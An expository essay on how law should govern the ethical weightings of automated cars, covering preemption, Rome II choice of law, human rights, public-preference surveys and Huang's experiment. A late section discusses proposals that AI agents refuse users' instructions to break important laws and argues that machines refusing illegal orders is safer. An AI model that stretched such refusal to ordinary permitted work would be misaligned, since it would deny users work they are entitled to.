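In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), Alexis Geier argued that a 1987 Honda Accord was defectively designed because it had no airbag. She had crashed the car into a tree while wearing her seat belt. The federal standard required manufacturers to fit passive restraints, which work without any action by the occupant, in only some of their cars, and let them choose between airbags and alternatives such as automatic belts. The Court ruled against Geier, five to four. It reasoned that the Department of Transportation had deliberately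 sought a mix of devices and a gradual introduction, partly to win public acceptance, and that a state rule requiring airbags in all similar cars would have obstructed that plan.

*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) also concerned a choice that a standard had left to manufacturers. Thanh Williamson died in a Mazda minivan while wearing a lap belt in a rear seat next to the aisle. Her family argued that Mazda should have fitted a lap-and-shoulder belt, but the standard allowed either type in that seat. The Court unanimously let the claim proceed because the department had allowed lap belts mainly due to the cost of the alternative and was not particularly trying to preserve a variety of belts.

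A federal standard defeats a state-law design claim if the company could not have obeyed both the standard and the state's rule, or if the claim would obstruct an important purpose of the standard. The standard does not defeat a claim merely because it gave the company a choice.

Suppose NHTSA required every automated car to give each person's risk a weight of 1, and three families sued a manufacturer that complied:

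- **A passenger's family** argues that the car should have given him a weight of 3 and not swerved into a barrier. The claim fails, because the company could not lawfully have used that weight.
- **A child's family** argues that the car passed a parked SUV too fast. The claim can go ahead, because a car with equal weights can also drive more slowly.
- **An 80-year-old's family** argues that the harm model should have allowed for her frailty. The result depends on NHTSA's purpose. If the agency regulated only the weights, the claim resembles *Williamson*. If it meant to stop age from affecting a car's path at all, the claim would obstruct that purpose, as in *Geier*.

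A looser standard would cause more disputes. If NHTSA barred only passenger weights above 1, a pedestrian's family could argue that the company should have chosen 0.5. The company could have obeyed both the federal standard and the rule the family proposes, so the outcome would depend on why NHTSA left the choice open. The company would have the stronger argument under *Geier* if the agency wanted to compare the results of different settings, and the family would have it under *Williamson* if the agency lacked the evidence to go further. NHTSA could prevent much of this litigation by explaining its reasons when it issued the standard, since the Court paid close attention to the government's account in both cases.

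Manufacturers cannot use this defence for a value setting today, because no standard exists that a claim could conflict with. A regulator's inaction does not normally help them either. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court allowed a claim that a boat engine needed a propeller guard, even though the Coast Guard had decided not to require one.

### A tuned car crosses a border

Suppose a manufacturer sells the same model in Germany and in Country A, which is outside the EU and has no rule on value settings. The German version weights everyone's risk equally. In Country A, the software gives people over 70 a weight of 0.6, fitted to a national survey, and everyone else a weight of 1. An owner takes his car from Country A to Munich and lets it drive itself. In an emergency, it must head towards either a 75-year-old woman, who would face a 5% risk of death, or a 40-year-old man, who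 would face a 4% risk. The weighted risks are 0.6 × 5 = 3 for the woman and 1 × 4 = 4 for the man, so the car heads towards the woman and kills her. The German version would have headed towards the man because his unweighted risk was lower.

Her family can claim compensation from the owner and his insurer under German traffic law, whatever weights the car used. If they also sue the manufacturer over the design, a German court must first decide which country's law applies. Under an EU regulation of 2007 known as Rome II, the court works through these options in order:

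1. the law of the country where both the victim and the manufacturer are based, if it is the same one;
2. the law of the country where the victim lived, if the product was on sale there;
3. the law of the country where the buyer acquired the product, if it was on sale there;
4. the law of the country where the injury happened, if the product was on sale there.

The court can apply another country's law if the case is clearly more closely connected with that country. A manufacturer that could not have foreseen the sale of such a product in the country whose law is chosen can require the court to apply its home country's law instead.

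The woman lived in Germany and the model is on sale there, so German law should apply. The manufacturer could object that it never sold the version with the 0.6 weight in Germany. If the court treated that version as a different product, the law of Country A, where the owner bought the car, would apply instead. The company would then have benefited from the tuning itself.

This argument will probably fail. The exception for unforeseeable sales covers products "of the same type", which suggests that a change in software does not make the car a new product. The crash also happened in Germany, where the victim lived. Even if the law of Country A applied, Rome II directs the court to take account of the safety rules in force where the accident happened. The car also lacked the approval it needed to drive itself in Munich, which would strengthen the family's case.

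If the 75-year-old had been a tourist from Country A, the law of Country A would probably have governed her family's claim, even though the same car hit her on the same street. The software can detect which country the car is in but not where each pedestrian lives, so weights set by country cannot always match the law that applies to the victim.

Other courts use different rules. France, Spain and the Netherlands, for example, apply a 1973 Hague convention to product claims. Most American states apply the law of the state with the closest relationship to the injury, usually the state where it happened. A car designed to meet Texas law that injures someone in California will normally have to meet California's test.

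### What manufacturers can still tune

A manufacturer could have its cars switch weights at the border to meet each country's approval rules, but this would also help claimants. If a company sells a car in Arizona that weights people by age, and the same model in Germany with equal weights, it has already built the reasonable alternative design that most American states require claimants to present, and shown that it works.

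A manufacturer that sells worldwide has good reason to drop age weights even where they are legal, because using equal weights everywhere would be simpler. A car that ignores age when weighing lives complies with the bans on weighing personal traits in the EU and the Japanese guidelines, and in the United States its manufacturer avoids having to defend an age preference to a jury.

Regulators leave more room for local driving habits. Experts working on guidance for the UN rules proposed that manufacturers explain how they allow for "national specificities" when they compare a car with a competent and careful driver, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The guidance went to the UN forum's session in November 2026. Under Britain's tenth draft principle, cars should similarly suit the territory where they operate. If a manufacturer relies on data from human drivers, the data must sufficiently represent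 British drivers who are sober and attentive and who follow the traffic rules.

A manufacturer could therefore design its cars to wait longer at junctions in one country than in another. Where traffic law sets no minimum passing distance, it could also have them pass cyclists as closely as careful local drivers do. Passing this closely would move risk from passengers to cyclists without using anyone's personal characteristics.

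## Should law override learned moral preferences?

Imagine a country with no rule on value settings, where a national survey supports a weight of 0.6 for people over 70 and 1.3 for a car's passengers. Lawmakers there could treat these learned preferences in three ways:

- full override: a statute fixes every weight, for instance at 1 for everyone, and nobody consults the survey;
- limits: a statute bans some weights, such as those based on age, and manufacturers fit the others to the survey, so older people count as 1 and passengers as 1.3;
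- advice: lawmakers study the survey, debate it and write their own rule, and engineers build only that rule into cars.

EU regulation comes closest to the limits approach. But it doesn't require manufacturers to consult the public on questions it leaves open, such as whether a car may consider the number of lives at stake, so for now manufacturers decide these questions themselves.

### Why popularity may not be enough

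The human-rights case for full override combines the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights with Article 14, which requires states to secure the Convention's rights without discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, birth "or other status". A state that let cars always steer towards older people would protect their lives less than other people's, no matter how many survey respondents approved.

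This argument gives a state good reason to ban an age weight, but it doesn't prove that the state must do so. The Convention binds states, so a carmaker's software matters under it only because the state allowed it or failed to prevent it. Article 14 does not list age. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted age as an "other status", but it lets states justify distinctions by age more easily than distinctions by race.

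Negligence law gives another reason to override learned preferences, because courts decide what a reasonable person would have done without polling the public. In *Healthcare at Home v Common Services Agency* (2014), the UK Supreme Court explained that the reasonable person is a legal standard, so testimony from real people about how they would have acted is irrelevant. If a car spared a pensioner and killed a child because a survey found that most people in the country wanted cars to protect the old, the survey would not prove that the manufacturer had taken reasonable care. Parliament could protect the company by authorising the survey's weights in a statute, but the child's family might then have nobody to sue.

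In *The Immoral Machine*, the philosopher John Harris (2019) attacks the whole project of learning moral preferences from the public. He accuses the Moral Machine's researchers of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about cars, morality and the law. He reconstructs their argument in four steps and thinks it fails at each one. The researchers find out what the public prefers, tell buyers and manufacturers that cars programmed to follow those preferences have the best solutions, treat the public's agreement as a moral licence, and conclude that companies may program cars to spare some people and condemn others.

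In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), two shipwrecked English sailors had killed and eaten a cabin boy to stay alive. Much of the public sympathised with them, but the court rejected necessity as a defence and convicted them of murder. The Crown then reduced their death sentences to six months in prison. In 2000, English judges did accept necessity when they allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, knowing that the weaker twin would die, but they confined the ruling to that case. An engineer cannot limit a rule to one case, because the software will apply it in every car.

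Immanuel Kant's political philosophy explains why a law might have authority that a survey lacks, even if both lead to the same weight in an autonomous system. In Kant's view, free and equal people will reasonably disagree about their rights, and none of them has a natural right to impose an answer on the others. Only public law can settle such disputes fairly, because it comes from institutions to which everyone could consent. A survey has no elected representatives, no separation of powers and no court to protect the minority, so even if 70% of respondents want cars to favour the young, their preference has no authority over everyone else.

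Most of this objection is about procedure, so it would weaken if an elected parliament debated and enacted the age weight. But a Kantian can still reject a law that denies people's basic equality, such as one that creates a caste system, and might place an age weight in the same category.

### What full override leaves out

The Moral Machine's creators reject the role that Harris gives them. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, members of the team write that nobody should translate the answers directly into policy or hand them to engineers. They want surveys to inform officials alongside opinion polls and public comments on draft rules. An online survey can reach far more people than the comment process in the United States, because few people outside the affected industries hear when agencies invite comments, and the technical language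 discourages many who do.

This is the advice approach, and it answers Harris's main complaint because lawmakers remain responsible for the decision. Harris's four steps better fit the voting system that Noothigattu and colleagues built from the same data, because it would put the public's average weights into a car. But even that system was meant to apply legal constraints first.

The strongest practical argument against ignoring the public is that people can refuse to use the machine, and even a perfect moral rule does no good in a machine that nobody uses. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan point out in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* that people who dislike a car's ethics can decline to buy it. Those who dislike the rules for allocating organs can decline to become donors, and American voters can elect judges who promise not to use sentencing software.

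Surveys suggest that the risk is real for cars. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) cites earlier research in which people rated their willingness to buy different cars from 1 to 100. They gave a car that protected its passengers 50, and one that would sacrifice them to save more people 19. They also said they would be less likely to buy a self-driving car if the government required it to sacrifice its passengers to save more people.

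Whether a law requiring equal weights saves lives depends on how many buyers refuse such cars and drive themselves. In the earlier example of a fleet that met 1,000 emergencies, passenger-favouring cars killed 100 people and equal-weight cars killed 46. Suppose that human drivers would have killed 300 over the same distance. If the law led 20% of buyers to go back to driving themselves, about 97 people would die, slightly fewer than with passenger-favouring cars. If 25% did so, about 110 would die, more than with passenger-favouring cars.

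Supporters of full override can reasonably reply that buyers who say they prefer a passenger-favouring car may be imagining a choice between two self-driving cars, and that a law applying to every manufacturer would remove that choice. Many regulators have banned bull bars because these metal grilles on the front of some vehicles increase the risk to pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Savulescu and his co-authors think governments could offer incentives for buying the more ethical car, or even use coercion.

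Bonnefon and colleagues say that a government needs to know what people find acceptable, whether it plans to accommodate them or to persuade them. Buyers' refusal is therefore a reason to ask the public, but not necessarily to obey it. Such refusal matters mainly for the weight a car gives its passengers. In one of Bigman and Gray's studies, about 90% of Americans preferred to allow a car that ignored personal features, so a ban on weighing lives by age should drive away few buyers.

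Law can fully override learned moral preferences only if it specifies what the system should do. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) refers to the "(non-)regulation" of dilemmas in Germany's 2021 act, which does not mention the number of lives at stake. If lawmakers ignore surveys and also leave a choice unregulated, manufacturers will make it according to their own preferences, which have even less claim to represent the public than survey results do.

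The Kantian view can fill some of these gaps. Pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway tram is plainly illegal, so a machine must not do it, even to save five people. The tram's driver, however, has a legal duty of care to both the five people ahead and the one person on the side track. When legal duties conflict and the law does not settle the matter, a machine may use an ethical principle such as minimising harm if a reasonable legal argument supports the result, but someone still has to choose the principle.

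### Refining public preferences

Savulescu and his co-authors doubt that experts can make that choice alone. Utilitarians would divert a tram that is about to kill five people, even if it would then kill one, because they want the best overall result. Some philosophers who put duties first would not. A strict egalitarian would toss a coin to give all six people a 50% chance of survival. The theories also rest partly on philosophers' intuitions, which depend on the wording of a question much as other people's do. Savulescu and his co-authors warn that excluding the public could replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

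Experts can disagree just as much in practice. Bonnefon and his co-authors compare the points that two American kidney exchanges gave patients before 2016. One gave 2 points to a 17-year-old and 3 to a patient at the donor's transplant centre, so youth counted for less than location. The other gave 100 and 25 points respectively, so youth counted four times as much as location.

The method that Savulescu and colleagues propose adapts John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts moral judgments and principles until they fit together. Their version uses the judgments of the public:

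1. Researchers survey the public and discard answers that depend on irrelevant wording, passing moods or an unrepresentative sample.
2. Where possible, groups of citizens discuss the issue in depth.
3. Policymakers and experts compare the remaining preferences with the leading moral theories and with professional guidelines.
4. They give more weight to a preference that fits several theories, and drop one that most theories reject, however popular it is.

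This is a more demanding form of the advice approach because its result is a recommendation for a democratic legislature. Savulescu and his co-authors apply it to three families of theory. One is the contractualist family, in which the right rules are those people would choose if they did not know who they would be.

| Preference | Kantian view | Utilitarian view | Contractualist view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
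| Save women over men | Rejects it | Rejects it | Rejects it | Drop it |
| Save more lives | Gives everyone an equal chance instead | Supports it | Supports it | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save the young over the old | Rejects it | Supports it | Probably supports it for large age gaps | Needs more deliberation |
| Save non-disabled people first | Rejects it | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps, for the most severe disabilities | Needs more evidence |

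The table gives a clear result for sex, which no major theory treats as relevant. It is less useful for age, where lawmakers need more help, and the researchers admit that they have no ready method for handling preferences that some theories support and others reject. The result also depends on which theories are included. If the panel had included a second theory like Kant's, the vote on saving more lives would have been tied.

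The first step is also harder than it looks. Savulescu and his co-authors consider the Moral Machine's answers fairly robust, partly because people responded the same way to written and pictorial dilemmas. But that comparison would not show the effect of leaving out an option to treat people equally. In Bigman and Gray's survey, leaving out that option changed most of the answers.

Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, add human rights as a tie-breaker. Their book stages the debate between two imaginary professors, Principia, who distrusts surveys, and Skeptico, who thinks the public's answers have some value. Hölzer explains in his review that the tie-breaker settles whether the car should consider age. Moral theories conflict on this question, and so do surveys, but human rights include a right to equality, so the car should ignore age.

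Hölzer questions whether human rights add anything here, since a Kantian would already have reached the same conclusion. They do at least add legal authority, because states have signed human-rights treaties. Hölzer's more serious objection is that human rights can rule out some policies without showing which of the rest is best. For example, Kirchmair himself concluded that the right to life probably neither forbids nor requires software that minimises deaths, so human rights may not work as a tie-breaker on questions about the number of lives.

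### How the law changes people's answers

Both the limits approach and the advice approach assume that lawmakers can learn something from surveys beyond the law's own influence on people's answers. Huang (2019), in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, tested how far this is true.

He asked 952 American adults to imagine a car driven by an AI system called Charlie, with its owner in the back seat. When a tree falls into the road, Charlie swerves and the car heads towards two cyclists. Charlie can continue and seriously injure both cyclists, or swerve again into a deep ditch and seriously injure the owner. Each participant read one of three statements: the law required the car to prioritise its passengers, the law required it to minimise casualties without favouring its passengers, or the law did not address the situation.

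After answering a comprehension question, all the participants learned that Charlie had swerved into the ditch. They then judged whether this decision was morally prohibited, permissible or required.

| What participants read about the law | Prohibited | Permissible | Required | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect passengers | 16.4% | 53.1% | 30.6% | 311 |
| Minimise casualties | 9.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% | 331 |
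| No law on the matter | 8.1% | 57.1% | 34.8% | 310 |

The crash and Charlie's decision were the same in each group, but the share who considered the sacrifice morally required was 14.4 percentage points higher under the law on casualties than under the law on passengers. If the law made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

Compared with the third group, the law on passengers doubled the share who called the sacrifice prohibited but did not clearly reduce the share who called it required. The law on casualties raised the share who called it required but had no clear effect on the share who called it prohibited. Huang suggests that some people's views are too firm for a contrary law to change. He also suggests that people who hear that there is no law may infer that either choice is acceptable, which would draw them towards the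 middle answer.

A survey taken after a law comes into force is not independent evidence that the law is right. If Germans in 2035 overwhelmingly reject age weights, some may do so because German law has rejected age weights since 2021. Huang describes a possible feedback loop in which lawmakers choose a principle, the public comes to approve of it, and that approval supports more laws of the same kind. His experiment tested only the effect of law on opinion.

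Even a survey taken before any law on self-driving cars may reflect the rules for human drivers. In the Moral Machine survey, people in countries with a strong rule of law were more willing to protect pedestrians who cross legally over those who don't. This is only a correlation, but it fits Huang's result.

In the group that read that the law put passengers first, Charlie broke the law by swerving into the ditch, and about 84% of participants still found the decision permissible or required. The experiment therefore does not show that people simply adopt whatever the law requires. Huang's result also does not make people's answers worthless, because some participants may have treated the law as a sign of what other people had concluded after careful thought, which is a sensible reason to change one's mind. Others may believe that everyone should obey the law. The experiment could not separate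 these motives.

The study also covered only one crash and two possible laws, and it included no personal characteristics, so it provides no direct evidence about age weights. Its comprehension question was about the law, which may have led some participants to think the law was supposed to affect their answer. On the other hand, the story mentioned no penalty, and in Huang's earlier research on a runaway train, the law seemed to have more influence when participants read that the person who made the choice would be liable.

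Supporters of full override can use this result to partly answer the objection that people would refuse cars that minimise casualties, because a law requiring such cars might itself make people more willing to accept them. But Huang asked about morality, not about buying or riding in the car. Many people in the earlier surveys approved of cars that minimised deaths but did not want to own one.

Huang also asked the people who considered the sacrifice prohibited, about 106 in all, who was morally responsible. They could name more than one party:

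- the company that created Charlie: 66%;
- lawmakers: 43%;
- the car's owner: 32%;
- Charlie: 11%.

Lawmakers may therefore be blamed even if they leave the choice to manufacturers. Of the 25 objectors who had read that there was no law, nine (36%) still held lawmakers partly responsible, though this is a small sample.

### AI systems designed to obey the law

Some legal scholars would build obedience to law into AI systems generally. In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued that AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on a person's behalf, should refuse to break important laws, such as core constitutional and criminal law, even when their users tell them to. They had in mind high-stakes work such as government. Older proposals relied on programmers to translate each statute into code, but they pointed out that language models can already read and interpret laws written in ordinary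 language.

A law-following system would obey a rule whether or not anyone was likely to sue. The cars Bryan Casey described would ignore a rule that no one enforced, because they minimise the damages their maker expects to pay.

Engineers would still have to convert the law into constraints beforehand, because a car cannot interpret a statute in the half-second before a crash. A language model might help them by checking thousands of simulated crashes for possible violations, but its findings would be only as clear as the law. German lawyers, for example, are not sure whether a frail person's higher risk of injury counts as a personal characteristic under Germany's act, so a model's reading of the act would be uncertain too. In 2026 Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed a broader programme called legal alignment, which would also teach AI systems the methods that lawyers use to interpret unclear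 rules. That could make a system's reading easier to defend, but two carmakers' systems might still produce different defensible readings, and a regulator would have to choose one.

Unjust laws are a harder problem. Suppose a government orders carmakers to give members of an ethnic minority a weight of 0.5. Officials and engineers might delay, resign or leak the order, but software designed to obey would apply it in every car. A Kantian would exempt machines from laws that clearly violate basic equality. But someone must decide which laws those are, and if the manufacturer decides, it regains some of the power that the law was supposed to take away. Designing a machine to refuse illegal orders is safer than designing it to carry out every legal one. For cars, regulators should therefore limit what the software may do, and courts should be able to strike down a rule before engineers install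 it.

### The test of age

Whether the law fully overrides learned moral preferences or only sets limits on them, a 75-year-old and a 30-year-old both get a weight of 1, because a ban on age weights is one of the limits lawmakers are most likely to set.

Under the advice approach, lawmakers would receive conflicting surveys and could reach a different result. Most visitors to the Moral Machine spared the young when they had to choose, but 61.1% of people in one of Bigman and Gray's studies preferred equal treatment for all ages. A compromise might come from another study that Savulescu and his co-authors describe. People deciding which of two infants should receive intensive care favoured the one who would live much longer, but tended to prefer a coin toss when the difference was small, such as 40 years against 41. A parliament following this pattern might let cars favour the younger person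 only when the age gap exceeded 40 years.

Such a rule would work badly on the road. If a car's camera estimated that a 68-year-old was 72, the error could determine whether she or a 30-year-old was hit. A ban on age weights avoids this problem. The earlier comparison of three settings showed that a ban does not increase expected deaths, though it can lead to more years of life lost. Public support for age weights is also uncertain, and the older person who bears the extra risk has not agreed to it. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to override this preference even when a survey finds public support for it.

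The ban should apply to the weights a system gives to people's lives, but not automatically to its predictions of injury. Medical regulators try to separate a patient's expected benefit from the worth of her life for the same reason.

### The test of numbers

A ban on counting lives would cause many more deaths. In the earlier example of 100 emergencies, each with five people on one path and one on the other, the cars killed 500 people if they stayed on course and 100 if they steered towards the one person.

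The public is also more united on this question. In the intensive-care study, 107 of 109 participants chose to save five lives over one, and the other two wanted to toss a coin. Paulo and Kirchmair call the preference for saving the larger group perhaps their book's most important finding. They report that when people in Bigman and Gray's research could choose equal treatment, 81.6% still favoured the larger group and 17.9% chose equality. Based on the supplementary data for the second study, Hölzer suspects that the book reversed these two figures. If he is right, most people chose equal treatment, and one of the book's main pieces of evidence contradicts its finding. The intensive-care study and Bigman and Gray's first study would still support saving the larger group.

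Law can fully override learned preferences about how much importance to give an extra life only if lawmakers are willing to decide the question, and Germany's parliament and the EU have not done so. If the law only sets limits, manufacturers could follow each country's survey results within them. A car tuned to Japanese answers might then give less importance to an extra life than one tuned to American answers, but nobody has shown that Japanese pedestrians would agree to the additional deaths this could cause.

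The advice approach works better here, because the remaining disagreement is about when a car may base its choice on the number of people at risk. In a study that Paulo and Kirchmair cite, about 90% of people thought it permissible to divert a runaway tram towards one person to save five, but only about 10% thought it acceptable to push a man off a bridge to stop the tram. A legislature could draw a similar line by letting a car consider how many people are already in its path, but forbidding it to steer onto a pavement and hit someone who was safe.

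Lawmakers could survey the public about that rule, using risks instead of certain deaths and including an option to ignore numbers. Because of Huang's result, they should run the survey before announcing which rule they favour, and tell all participants the same thing about the current law.
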